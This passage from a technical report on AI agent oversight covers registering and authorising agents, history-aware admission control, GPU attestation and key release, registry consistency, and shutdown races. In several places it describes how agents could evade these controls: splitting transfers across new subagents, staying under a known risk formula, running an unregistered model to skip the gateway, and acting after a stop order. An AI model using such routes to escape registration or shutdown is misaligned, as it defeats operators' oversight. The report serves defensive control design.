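An administrator can set the option to "No". Agder in the cloud warns that this doesn't remove blueprints users have already made, so the company should also review any that appeared since late October. A company that turned off the older option for registering applications still has to change this one. It applies to every Entra customer, including those that don't use Agent 365.

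The setting doesn't block other ways to create identities. According to Topedia Blog, it doesn't affect existing blueprints or change the rules in Foundry. Microsoft explains that when an employee consents to an outside company's agent, Entra adds an object representing that agent's blueprint to the tenant. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that every new agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, gets an identity and that customers can't opt out.

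Blueprints in Microsoft Entra used to automatically receive permission to create agent identities. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, reports that from 4 November an administrator has to grant it explicitly, and that agents without the grant may get 403 errors when they try to create identities. A company can therefore give the permission to its launcher and withhold it from the orchestrator, so that no subagent gets an identity before the launcher has written that subagent's record.

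### Being registered and being authorised

When an execution is registered, the company knows about it and can connect it to an owner and a stop method. The execution still needs authorisation to take a particular action. The subagents that read public web pages and those that place orders both need records, but only those that place orders should be able to call the order tool. A gateway that forwarded any request from a registered agent would let the web-reading subagents place orders too.

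Google's design separates registration from permission. Even if an agent and a tool are both in Agent Registry, IAP blocks the call unless the agent has a separate role for reaching that tool. A request that passes this check must also satisfy the destination's own permissions. In Google's tutorial, the agent needs one role to pass the gateway and others to query the database behind it. Administrators can also allow only certain tools on an MCP server, or only those that read data.

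Careless settings can remove the distinction between registration and authorisation. For simplicity, the tutorial grants the gateway role to every Agent Runtime agent in the project, for every entry in the registry. As soon as Google automatically registered a new agent, that agent would be authorised to reach every registered tool. The company should instead grant one group of agents access to one tool at a time.

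### Judging an action by what came before it

Even authorising each call separately can miss a harmful series of calls. For example, an agent with permission to make a $500 transfer could make 500 of them, each of which may look acceptable by itself. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a check that considers the agent's earlier actions. The protocol, ACP, borrows admission control from Kubernetes and applies it to each action instead of each workload.

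To make a transfer, an agent first proves its identity, then presents a signed token showing that it may use this capability. The admission function calculates a risk score from the request and the agent's recent history, then admits the action, refuses it or escalates it for review. If it admits the action, it issues a single-use execution token and adds a signed entry to a log. The payment system must require the execution token, or an agent could skip the procedure.

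Identity and capability correspond roughly to registration and authorisation, and ACP adds history. To test the effect of history, Fernandez ran 500 valid requests for financial transfers, each with a risk score of 35, through two engines that scored requests in the same way. The engine without memory approved all 500. ACP let two go ahead without review, began escalating after three actions and began refusing after 11.

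The result shows that repeated actions need a check with memory, but this follows almost directly from the design, because an engine that treats each request separately can't count them. The result doesn't show how well ACP would distinguish theft from ordinary work. A legitimate batch of 500 similar payments could hit the same limits unless someone had raised them.

An earlier version of the scoring also blocked legitimate requests. It counted all of an agent's activity together, so many harmless operations in one place could raise the score of an unrelated, high-value request. The newer version counts activity separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource.

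That choice is a problem for companies with many subagents. In another test, several agents sent the same kind of request to one resource, and each got exactly two approvals before ACP escalated, so the total grows in proportion to the number of agents. The example company's 2,000 running subagents would get 4,000 approvals, and the 50 new subagents that start each second would add 100 more each second. An orchestrator could keep making transfers indefinitely by giving each pair to a new subagent. The company can prevent this by using the parent field in each record to count the actions of the orchestrator and all its subagents together.

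Keeping the history also takes time. ACP's median decision takes less than a microsecond, and with ten parallel workers and the history in local memory, it handled 920,000 requests a second. When Fernandez added a 5-millisecond delay to the history store, throughput fell to 470 requests a second. The example company's subagents make 500 calls a second at peak, so with that delay about 1,800 calls would be waiting after a minute. The company could run the check only on consequential actions such as orders and payments, or keep the history closer to the gateway.

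Fernandez checked ACP's rules with a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach. It found no violations in about 4.3 billion states with two agents. But rules that work as written can still miss an agent that knows them. In a further test, an adversary that knew the full scoring formula kept every request within the limits, so ACP never refused one. A separate monitor, which tracks how often requests reach the limits, detected the change three batches before that rate fell to zero. The company should therefore investigate a sudden drop in refusals as well as a rise.

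## Tying accelerator use to registered workloads with hardware attestation

An agent with its own model can avoid the gateway, but a large model needs accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI models use. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Accelerators are expensive, and a company usually has few enough to count, so they are a useful place for a gate. Suppose the example company has 32 accelerators in four of its cluster's machines and uses them to run a model trained on its own order data.

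The gates in earlier sections depend on software that some administrator can change. An administrator of one of the four machines could replace the program that checks for records with one that approves everything. Remote attestation lets another machine detect the change, because a chip signs a report of the loaded software with a key that the administrator can't read.

### How a chip proves what a machine has loaded

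The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a reference document for remote attestation, names three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, partly by intercepting the traffic between the chip and its software:

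1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique key into the GPU and signs a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware, which means calculating digests of it. It combines a secret fixed in the hardware with some of these measurements to derive a second key for signing reports.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce and 64 records of measurements.
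5. The verifier checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. If any measurement differs, the GPU fails.

Without the nonce, an administrator could start the approved software, save its report, switch to other software and present the old report.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a verified attestation report gives the GPU's model and unique ID, its driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. It doesn't identify the AI model or the agent, so a genuine GPU running an unregistered agent would pass. Evidence about the workload has to come from the rest of the machine.

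### Trusted platform modules and confidential computing

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, or an equivalent part of a larger one, found in most modern laptops and servers. It has registers that software can add measurements to but can't set freely. For each new measurement, the TPM calculates

new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ measurement),

where ‖ means that it joins the two together. The result depends on every measurement and their order, so a program that loads later can't hide an earlier one. The TPM can sign these values together with a nonce.

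TPM attestation can prove that a server started with the approved operating system and launcher. But a TPM doesn't protect the server's memory, so an administrator who takes control after startup could read a model's key from memory. Programs that start later also go unrecorded unless the operating system measures them.

Confidential computing protects the memory too. Some Intel and AMD processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's administrators don't have. The processor also signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can extend the protected area to the accelerator, although *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both.

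The protection can now run with little loss of speed when a model is answering requests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with the protection on and off. Throughput fell by about 1–3% in well-configured systems, so the example company would need at most about one extra accelerator for its 32. The loss rose to 30–40% with standard software settings, and was 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. The paper didn't measure how much time attestation adds at startup, but a model server starts far less often than a subagent.

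### Releasing the model's key only to a registered server

The company can store its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in encrypted form and keep the key in a separate key service. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes most of the following design. The check against the company's registry is an addition:

1. The company builds and signs the model server's image, encrypts the weights, and registers the expected measurements of the image, the virtual machine and the GPU.
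2. The launcher writes a record for a new model server and starts it in a confidential virtual machine with its execution ID.
3. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys and asks the key service for the model's key. It receives a fresh nonce.
4. It collects reports from the processor and the GPU, and ties them to the nonce, its public key and the execution ID.
5. The verifier compares the reports with the registered measurements.
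6. The key service looks up the execution ID. The record must be valid and unused, and must name this image and this requester.
7. The key service encrypts the model's key so that only this virtual machine can read it, and marks the record as used.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The sixth step is necessary because every copy of an image has the same measurements, so an unregistered second copy of the approved server would pass the other checks. kvant, a company that builds on the same open-source tools as NVIDIA, makes the related point in *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) that a genuine signed report isn't enough to establish trust in the workload.

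An unregistered server can still start, but it can't read the model:

| What asks for the key | What it gets |
|---|---|
| A registered server with the expected software | The key |
| A second copy of that server without a record | A refusal, because the registry has no record of it |
| A registered server that someone has altered | A refusal, because a measurement differs |
| A program presenting yesterday's report | A refusal, because the nonce is old |
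| A registered server while the verifier is unreachable | An error and no key |

The key service should log the last case separately. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* distinguishes a denial from a failure in one of the key service's dependencies, and calls for the request's ID and the policy version in either case. An operator can then tell an unregistered server from an outage. A driver update can also cause refusals because it changes the measurements, so the company should register the new values before installing the update.

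In this design, the record belongs to the model server, which may answer calls from thousands of agents. The server should accept calls only from the gateway, which checks each agent's own record. Otherwise, an unregistered agent could use a registered server.

NVIDIA's design has a different purpose, which is to let model developers install their models on customers' machines while keeping control of the weights. The developer runs the key service or sets its policy. So if the example company rented a model this way, cancelling its own record would not affect key release unless the developer agreed to consult the company's registry.

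### When the record is cancelled after the key is in memory

If an operator cancels the server's record while the server is running, the key service will refuse any new request, but it can't take back the decrypted weights already in the server's memory.

The quickest remedy is for the gateway to stop forwarding calls to the server. The company can also build the server to renew its permission every minute and shut down if the key service denies the request or doesn't respond. Someone could remove that check from the image, but the altered image would have different measurements and would never receive the key. If the company relied on this check alone and the server handled all 500 of the subagents' calls a second, it could answer up to 30,000 more calls after the cancellation.

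Finally, the operator can turn off the virtual machine. Confidential computing protects the contents of memory but not availability, as Gu and colleagues note, so whoever controls the host can always stop the machine. This is useful for shutting down an agent, though a cloud customer may consider it a weakness. The GPU can then delete its session keys and wipe its memory during a reset. The company should also re-encrypt the stored weights with a new key in case the old one leaked.

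### Controlling the accelerator as well as the model

Encrypting the company's model doesn't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it on the same accelerators. The GPU doesn't check a registry before it accepts work. Even in the H100's confidential mode, software in the virtual machine controls whether the GPU becomes ready after attestation.

Kubernetes can limit who gets an accelerator. With its Dynamic Resource Allocation feature, a pod requests a device and the scheduler assigns one. According to Sharma and colleagues, version 1.37 made device taints stable. These marks keep the scheduler from giving a device to ordinary workloads. The company could taint all 32 accelerators and let only registered pods request an exception, called a toleration. The admission gate has to enforce that rule, because a developer could otherwise write the toleration into the request.

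A pod can request a device through a separate claim object or directly in its own description, so the gate must also cover both routes. A claim is a poor substitute for a record because a feature now in beta lets a group of pods share a single claim.

The same release made pod certificates stable. This feature gives each pod a private key and a certificate that other services can check. The company chooses the program that issues the certificates, so it could write one that issues them only to pods with a valid record and stops renewing them when someone cancels the record. The certificate doesn't prove anything about the hardware unless the program also requires an attestation report.

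As with the admission gate, someone with full control of a machine could bypass these controls and use its GPUs directly. The company can add attestation to the controls, but no available combination makes the chip itself block an unregistered workload.

### What is available and what people have proposed

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | What it does to an unregistered workload |
|---|---|---|
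| GPU attestation services | Available | Nothing directly; they give another service grounds to refuse |
| Key release after attestation | Available | Withholds the encrypted model, if the policy includes a registry check |
| Pod certificates | Stable in Kubernetes | Can withhold an identity |
| Device taints | Stable in Kubernetes | Can withhold an accelerator in the cluster |
| Location verification | Optional tools and prototypes; US lawmakers propose to require it for exports | Nothing; it concerns where a chip is |
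| Chips that refuse unlicensed work | Proposed | Could refuse to run it |

Intel documents how its attestation service works with NVIDIA's: Intel's verifies the processor and NVIDIA's verifies the GPU. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a product with separate policies for processor evidence, GPU evidence and the release of secrets. The registration check belongs in the policy on secrets. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce that its design for confidential containers is generally available, initially on systems with GPUs such as the H100 and H200.

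The proposals come mostly from efforts to stop chip smuggling. In 2025, US Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track exported chips and keep them from booting without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Such a licence would cover the chip, not the program running on it. To work as a registration gate, the chip would have to check a permit for each workload before accepting it.

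Location verification is closer to use. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Adding a delay can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends combining this method with a central registry of chips.

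The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would require checks of this general kind on exported AI chips. The Senate is considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes versions of the defence bill passed by the full House and by the Senate Armed Services Committee. In November, Congress was still negotiating the bill, and the final text was expected in December.

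Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reveal whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. Periodic inspections or location checks could satisfy the requirement. Stricter mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to move chips.

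None of this would give the example company a registration gate. The quoted requirement concerns where exported chips are, so a chip in an approved data centre could still run unregistered agents. Location checks can help a company keep track of its own hardware, though. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses them on its own AI chips to guard against theft.

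### Objections to gates in hardware

Attestation shows only what a machine loaded. As with a signed image, the agent can still follow a harmful instruction or download unchecked code. The company can reduce the risk from unchecked code by restricting what happens inside the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a fixed policy in its design can stop the host from running unauthorised commands there. The gateway and the limits on each agent's permissions have to deal with harmful instructions.

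Older chips are a bigger problem for coverage. Many GPUs can't produce these reports, and smaller models run on ordinary processors. A company can manage its old accelerators by listing them and either retiring them or keeping them away from agents. Chips already sold around the world are much harder to control, although software updates might add location checks to some of them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says prototypes already work on the H100.

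People also disagree about whether tracking is practical. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that knowing a chip's location means little without knowing who uses it. In March 2026 the US chip industry's association called the Act's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could implement them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a Georgetown University research centre, also finds location verification feasible at a significant cost, though it warns of serious shortcomings. The sceptics now have the weaker case on feasibility, but their point about who uses a chip still stands, and that is the point that matters for registration.

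Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks that defeat some of these hardware protections, so the company should keep attested machines in locked rooms that few people can enter. The software around the chip is also a concern. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, which puts it far short of Anderson's standard of smallness. They also found that some control information travelled unprotected between the processor and the GPU, and reported this to NVIDIA.

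Attestation also concentrates power in NVIDIA, which issues the GPUs' certificates, can revoke them, publishes the reference values and runs a verification service. A mistake or outage at NVIDIA could keep a company's model servers from starting. NVIDIA says its verification service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. A company can send NVIDIA less information by running its own verifier, but it would still have to trust NVIDIA's certificates.

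Chips that refused unlicensed work would give far more power to whoever issued the licences. A government that issued them could stop a dangerous system, but it could also block the workloads of a political opponent or a foreign hospital. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American chips with such controls. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks to avoid conflicts of interest, but that wouldn't settle who should decide which workloads may run. A company that releases keys through its own service avoids giving that decision to a chipmaker or a government. However, whoever controls the key service can stop every model that depends on it, so the company should require two people to approve any change to its policy for releasing keys.

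## Keeping the registry correct when agents start other agents quickly

At peak, the example company's orchestrator requests 50 subagents a second, and each needs its own record. The launcher can wait for the registry to save the record before starting a subagent, or start the subagent immediately and send the record afterwards. Waiting slows every start a little, but without it the registry is always missing the newest subagents. This matters most in a shutdown, when an operator works from the registry while new subagents are still starting.

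### Waiting for the record or letting it follow

Only synchronous registration guarantees that a record exists before its execution starts. It delays the start until the record is durable, meaning the record would survive a machine failure. Eventually consistent registration lets the execution start before the record appears.

The vocabulary comes from databases that keep several copies of their data. *Eventually Consistent* (2008), an article about Amazon's systems from All Things Distributed, defines strong consistency as a guarantee that any read after a completed write returns the new value. Under eventual consistency, reads may return the old value for a while, a period the article calls the inconsistency window. During this window, a running subagent may be missing from the company's registry.

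Waiting for a reply isn't enough if the registry replies too early. Suppose it keeps N copies of each record, reports a write as complete once W copies have it, and reads from R copies. If

W + R > N,

every read includes at least one copy with the newest value. With three copies, the company can set W and R to 2 and keep working when one machine fails. With W = 1, the registry could confirm a record and then lose the only machine that had it, leaving a running subagent without a record.

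The company could build its registry on etcd, the database that Kubernetes uses. According to its documentation, etcd guarantees that every completed write is durable and that reads are current by default. Programs can also subscribe to changes, but the notifications normally arrive about 10 milliseconds late, with no upper limit, so a gate shouldn't rely on them to detect cancelled records. Guaranteeing that a read is current adds little delay. In an old benchmark in etcd's *Performance*, a read took 0.7 milliseconds with that guarantee and 0.3 without it.

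Microsoft faced this choice with Orleans, a framework that spreads many small program objects across a group of servers. Microsoft's *Orleans grain directory* describes the original directory of running objects as eventually consistent and warns that an unstable cluster could occasionally start the same object twice. If the object were a subagent that places orders, the second copy might repeat the first one's purchases. Microsoft replaced the directory with a strongly consistent one in version 9.0.

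Some protocols require early registration without making anything wait for it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for reporting what agents are doing, requires an agent to register before it sends any other event. But the agent typically registers at start-up, when it is already running.

### What a delay hides and what it costs

Multiplying the start rate by the average lifetime gives 2,000 live subagents, and using the delay in place of the lifetime gives the approximate number missing from the list. If 50 subagents start per second and their records arrive two seconds late, about 100 running subagents are missing at any moment. A subagent that finishes within two seconds never appears on the list while it is running.

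Comparing totals wouldn't reveal the problem. If reports of finished subagents also arrive two seconds late, the list includes about 100 that have already ended and omits about 100 that have just started, so the total stays near 2,000.

With synchronous registration and a write that takes 20 milliseconds, about 50 × 0.02 = 1 write is in progress on average. The wait adds 0.05% to a 40-second run. It is also short compared with the overhead of starting a subagent, which *AgentSpawn* (2026), a system that divides coding work among subagents, estimates at 2 to 5 seconds. The orchestrator may not have to wait at all, because the company's launcher could accept a request, let the orchestrator carry on, and start the subagent once its record is durable. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the call that starts a subagent similarly returns control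 to the main agent.

The launcher needs to be able to write several records at once, even if only one write is in progress on average. Writing one record at a time, at 20 milliseconds each, it could write 50 a second. That would only match the rate of new requests at the peak, so any queue from a burst would remain until the peak ended. With ten writes in progress at once, it could clear a burst of 500 requests in a second.

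Twenty milliseconds is a realistic write time. OKD's *etcd practices* explains that a change must reach a majority of etcd's members, so a write takes at least a network round trip plus the time to save the data. In the old benchmark, three machines took 1.6 milliseconds per write with one client. With 1,000 clients, they handled about 50,000 writes a second, and each write took 20 milliseconds on average.

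Even elaborate registration can be fast enough. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) tested a registry that checks who controls the agent's web domain, issues certificates and adds an entry to a public log. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average, and 99% of registrations finished within 153 milliseconds. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second. At 58 milliseconds each, the example company would have about three registrations in progress at any time.

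### Reserve, start, confirm, renew, expire

A record should also have a lease, so that a crashed subagent doesn't stay on the list as running. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights for a limited time. In this design, the lease is a subagent's permission to run, and it lapses unless renewed.

1. Reserve: the launcher sends the registry the subagent's details with a request number. The registry writes a record marked "reserved" and replies with an execution ID once the record is durable.
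2. Start: the launcher asks the cluster to create a pod with that ID. The admission gate checks the record, and a node starts the container.
3. Confirm: the program that watches the cluster's pods marks the record "running" and adds the pod's location and Kubernetes ID.
4. Renew: a supervisor on the node, outside the agent's control, renews the 15-second lease every five seconds while the subagent runs.
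5. Expire: when the subagent ends, the watching program marks the record "ended". If renewals stop and nothing has reported an end, the lease expires and the supervisor stops the subagent. The registry keeps the record, marked "expired", until a check confirms that the subagent has gone.

Ray, a system for running Python programs across many machines, also registers workers first. According to O'Reilly's *Remote Actors*, the program that creates an actor (a long-lived worker) registers it with a central service and waits for the reply. The rest of the creation then happens in the background.

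A crash can interrupt the company's procedure at any point:

| What fails | What remains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher, before the registry saves the record | Neither a record nor an execution | The launcher requests a record again |
| The network, after the registry saves the record but before the reply arrives | A record without an execution | The launcher repeats its request number and gets the same record |
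| The launcher, after the reply but before it requests the pod | A record without an execution | The watching program cancels the record after about a minute |
| The launcher, after it requests the pod | Both, with the record still marked "reserved" | The watching program finds the pod and confirms it |
| The watching program, before it confirms | Both, but the record lacks the Kubernetes ID | After restarting, it compares every pod with the registry |
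| The subagent, while running | A record without an execution | The watching program marks the record "ended" |
| The supervisor, while the subagent runs | Both, with an expired lease | The cluster deletes the pod, and the record stays until the pod has gone |

None of these crashes leaves an execution without a record. If the launcher started the pod before registering it, a crash between the two steps would leave an unrecorded execution. A surplus record is the safer error partly because an operator can investigate it by looking up one ID in one place, while finding an unrecorded execution requires searching every machine.

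### Why a timeout proves so little

If no pod has appeared a minute after a reservation, the launcher has probably crashed, but the request for the pod may only be late. If the registry deleted the record, the pod could then start without one. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a protocol for agents that change databases. Its reservations move from "reserved" to "consumed" on proof that the change went through, or to "released" on proof that it never can. A timeout or a missing reply never releases a reservation, so one may stay stuck forever, which is inconvenient but safe.

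The watching program can follow the same rule. It first cancels the record, so the gate will refuse the ID from then on. Then it waits for any request the gate has already approved, looks for the pod once more, and only then marks the record "never started".

Leases have a related weakness. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that pauses while it holds a lease, wakes after the lease has expired and continues without noticing. Checking the lease just before acting doesn't prevent this, because the pause may come between the check and the action. A message can also arrive late. In an incident at GitHub that Kleppmann cites, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, more than twice the average life of the company's subagents.

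Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock service grants a lease. The service that receives requests stores the highest number it has processed and rejects anything lower. The example company can adapt this by giving the orchestrator's fleet a generation number, copying it into every record and permit, and raising it at each shutdown. The order tool must check this number. It would then reject an order that a subagent sent before the shutdown, even if the order arrived 90 seconds later.

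In Gray and Cheriton's design, the holder treats its lease as ending slightly early, to allow for message delays and differences between clocks. The supervisor could do the same by stopping a subagent after 14 seconds without a renewal instead of 15. The file server in their design also honours old leases after a crash, most simply by waiting for the longest one to expire before it allows any changes. A registry that has just restarted should likewise allow 15 seconds for renewals before it treats any record as expired.

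Renewals account for most of the registry's writes. Reserving, confirming and ending take three writes per subagent, or 150 a second. Another 400 a second come from 2,000 subagents each renewing every five seconds. The total of 550 is about 1% of etcd's throughput in the benchmark. A 60-second lease, renewed every 20 seconds, would cut renewals to 100 a second, but a subagent that lost contact with the registry could keep running for up to a minute.

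One renewal could also cover every subagent on a machine. In a simulation of web traffic, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues found that leasing whole volumes of data could cut messages at servers by 40% (*Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*). But these subagents are so short-lived that the company could drop renewals and give each one a fixed two-minute limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such limits so that agents shut themselves down if they lose their orchestrator.

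### Faster starts and what they give up

If 20 milliseconds is still too long, the registry can write 100 records in advance and issue a block of 100 single-use permits for the orchestrator's subagents. At 50 starts a second, a block lasts two seconds. If the launcher fetches the next block before the current one runs out, subagents can start without waiting for the registry. Every subagent still has a record before it starts.

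However, those records can't include each subagent's task, and up to 100 of them describe subagents that don't exist yet. Shutdown is a larger problem, because a gate that accepts permits without contacting the registry could admit another 100 subagents after the operator has ordered a stop, or 200 if the launcher already has the next block. The gate can prevent this by checking the current generation number. The launcher should hold the permits, since the orchestrator could pass them to something else.

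Distance also delays writes. According to etcd's *Performance*, a round trip typically takes around 50 milliseconds within the United States and can take 400 milliseconds between continents. If each write had to wait 400 milliseconds for a distant copy, 20 would be in progress at a time. A separate registry in each region avoids the wait, but no single registry has a complete and current list.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming and finding agents, stores each registration under several keys, so a distributed version faces the same trade-off. It must either tolerate temporary differences between the keys or coordinate them. The company can avoid conflicting entries by giving each record one home region and having the operator contact every region during a shutdown. If a region doesn't answer, nobody can tell whether it is still starting subagents. Each regional registry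 should therefore need a short lease from a central service to keep issuing records, so that a region that loses contact soon automatically stops issuing them.

A short lease can also replace the wait for each record. Suppose the launcher gets permission to start subagents for two seconds, and the registry extends it only after receiving the records of everything the launcher started in the previous two. At 50 starts a second, at most about 100 running subagents are unrecorded, even if the launcher crashes. This is still eventually consistent registration, so it breaks the promise that no agent runs unregistered, but it limits how many can. The company might accept that for subagents that read public web pages, but it shouldn't for those that place orders.

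A cap on live subagents limits how many can be missing from an outdated list and keeps a runaway orchestrator from flooding the registry, though it doesn't make any single start faster. The registry can enforce the cap at the reservation step. If 2,000 subagents are alive on average, a cap of 2,000 would often refuse legitimate work, because the number varies. If starts come at random, then 95% of the time the number is within about 90 of the average, so a cap of 2,200 would rarely do so. Surplus records count towards the cap until they are cleared, which is one reason to clear them promptly.

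Limits inside an agent framework are a poor substitute for a central cap on the total number of subagents. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, allows five subagents at once and three levels of nesting by default. If each agent applied the limit of five separately, three levels could contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents.

### The shutdown race

Even a perfect list starts to go out of date as soon as the operator reads it. Suppose the operator sends stop orders to the 2,000 listed subagents at 500 a second. The last order goes out after four seconds, and by then 200 more subagents have started. Stopping those takes another 0.4 seconds, during which 20 more start. Further rounds narrow the gap, but as long as a new subagent starts every 20 milliseconds, the operator never reaches the end of the list.

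Stopping the orchestrator first helps, but its requests may still be queued at the launcher. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may also have delegated work, scheduled later actions or launched programs that run independently, and that stopping it could trigger more activity. For example, an orchestrator that replaces failed subagents would request replacements when its subagents were stopped.

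Linux had a race of this kind in a feature that kills a whole group of processes. Brauner (2021) proposed documentation stating that the feature would correctly handle processes that were creating others at the time. Butt (2025), in *[PATCH] cgroup*, fixed a case in which it didn't. The kill operation set a flag, sent a kill signal to every process in the group and cleared the flag. A process could pass its last check for the signal just before the signal arrived, then add its new child to the group just after the operation cleared the flag, which left the child running.

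Butt's fix gives each group a number that goes up with every kill. Linux records the number when it begins to create a process and checks it again afterwards. If the number has changed, Linux kills the new process. Butt rejected a lock that would have made process creation and group kills take turns, because it could have stalled the kill when the system was already in trouble. Another version of Brauner's text advised anyone who needed strict guarantees to freeze the group before killing it.

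The company's operator should do both: freeze first, then check for anything that slipped through.

1. Close the gate. The registry stops issuing records, and the operator raises the generation number from 7 to 8. The admission gate now refuses every unused record and permit from generation 7, and the model gateway refuses that generation's calls.
2. Wait out the starts already admitted. Every copy of the gate has to confirm that it is using the new number. The operator then waits until each record marked "reserved" either has a pod or can no longer get one. If a start takes three seconds from reservation to running, about 150 are in progress when the gate closes.
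3. Stop everything on the list, including the orchestrator, and check that it has gone. The watching program keeps deleting any pod from generation 7 that turns up late.

In an emergency, the operator doesn't have to leave the listed subagents running during the second step's wait. Once the gate has closed, the operator can stop them immediately, then stop the late arrivals in a second pass. The wait is still necessary because without it, nobody could tell when the shutdown was complete.

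He and Yu use nearly the same sequence to change rules while agents are working. When an upgrade changes how their system identifies the locks a transaction needs, the system first stops admitting transactions prepared under the old rules. It then waits until every transaction already admitted has taken lasting effect or failed for good before activating the new rules. They stress that refusing new transactions isn't enough while any old one is still active. The company can use this sequence unchanged when it revises its registration rules. In a shutdown, it needs to wait only for starts to finish, not for the subagents' work, and it keeps the gate closed afterward.

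Gray and Cheriton's file server applied this principle before AI agents existed. It grants no new leases on a file while a change to that file is waiting, because otherwise the change might wait forever. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that neither of the two legal proposals it reviews for halting AI systems specifies the order in which to apply its measures. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, lists stopping the model's output, ending access, suspending a pattern of use and shutting the system down.

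The same race occurs inside a single agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares checking for a stop order once per step with checking before every tool start and every new request. Checking once per step has less overhead, but a tool can still start after the stop order arrives. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and none fully met the implied guarantee that nothing more happens after a stop. In some cases, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

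Khan's remedy is to require every action with outside effects to pass through a gate outside the framework, which blocks actions from cancelled runs. In tests, the gate added about a millisecond per write and sustained about 12,000 admissions a second, 24 times the 500 calls a second that the company's subagents make. Like the model gateway, it can stop only the actions that go through it.

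## Registry outages, exemptions and emergency access

The shutdown procedure works only if the registry is available. At peak, the example company's orchestrator requests 50 subagents per second, or 15,000 during a five-minute registry outage. A gate that fails open lets requests through when it can't check them, so all of these subagents would start without a record, while a gate that fails closed would refuse them all.

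In the cluster, more than one component determines whether an agent can start when the registry is down. The launcher needs a record before it creates a pod, so if it stops when the registry doesn't reply, nothing starts, whatever the webhook would have done. The webhook has a failure policy of "Ignore" (allow) or "Fail" (refuse), but the API server uses it only when the webhook times out or returns an error. If the webhook is working and only the registry is down, the webhook's own code determines whether the pod is allowed. According to Kubernetes, the API server counts refusals by the webhook separately from refusals caused by a webhook failure, so an operator can tell them apart.

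Failing closed can also end work already under way. With the 15-second leases described earlier, supervisors would stop all 2,000 running subagents soon after losing contact with the registry. A fixed two-minute limit avoids this because it doesn't need to be renewed.

Tasks refused during an outage also add to the load afterwards. Suppose the orchestrator keeps all 15,000 tasks and retries them once the outage ends. With a cap of 2,200 live subagents, each running for 40 seconds, the company can start 55 a second. New tasks use 50 of those starts, so the backlog shrinks by five a second and takes 50 minutes to clear. The orchestrator should therefore drop tasks that are no longer useful.

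### What common tools do by default

| Check | If it can't answer | Reason or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A Kubernetes admission webhook | Refuses | An administrator has to choose "Ignore" deliberately |
| Gatekeeper's rules | Allows | Its developers can't know how reliable each cluster is |
| Gatekeeper's check on exemption labels | Refuses | Otherwise someone could exempt a namespace during an outage |
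| Kyverno's rules | Refuses | Its developers chose the more secure default |
| Binary Authorization on GKE | Allows | GKE writes a "Fail open" message to the audit log |

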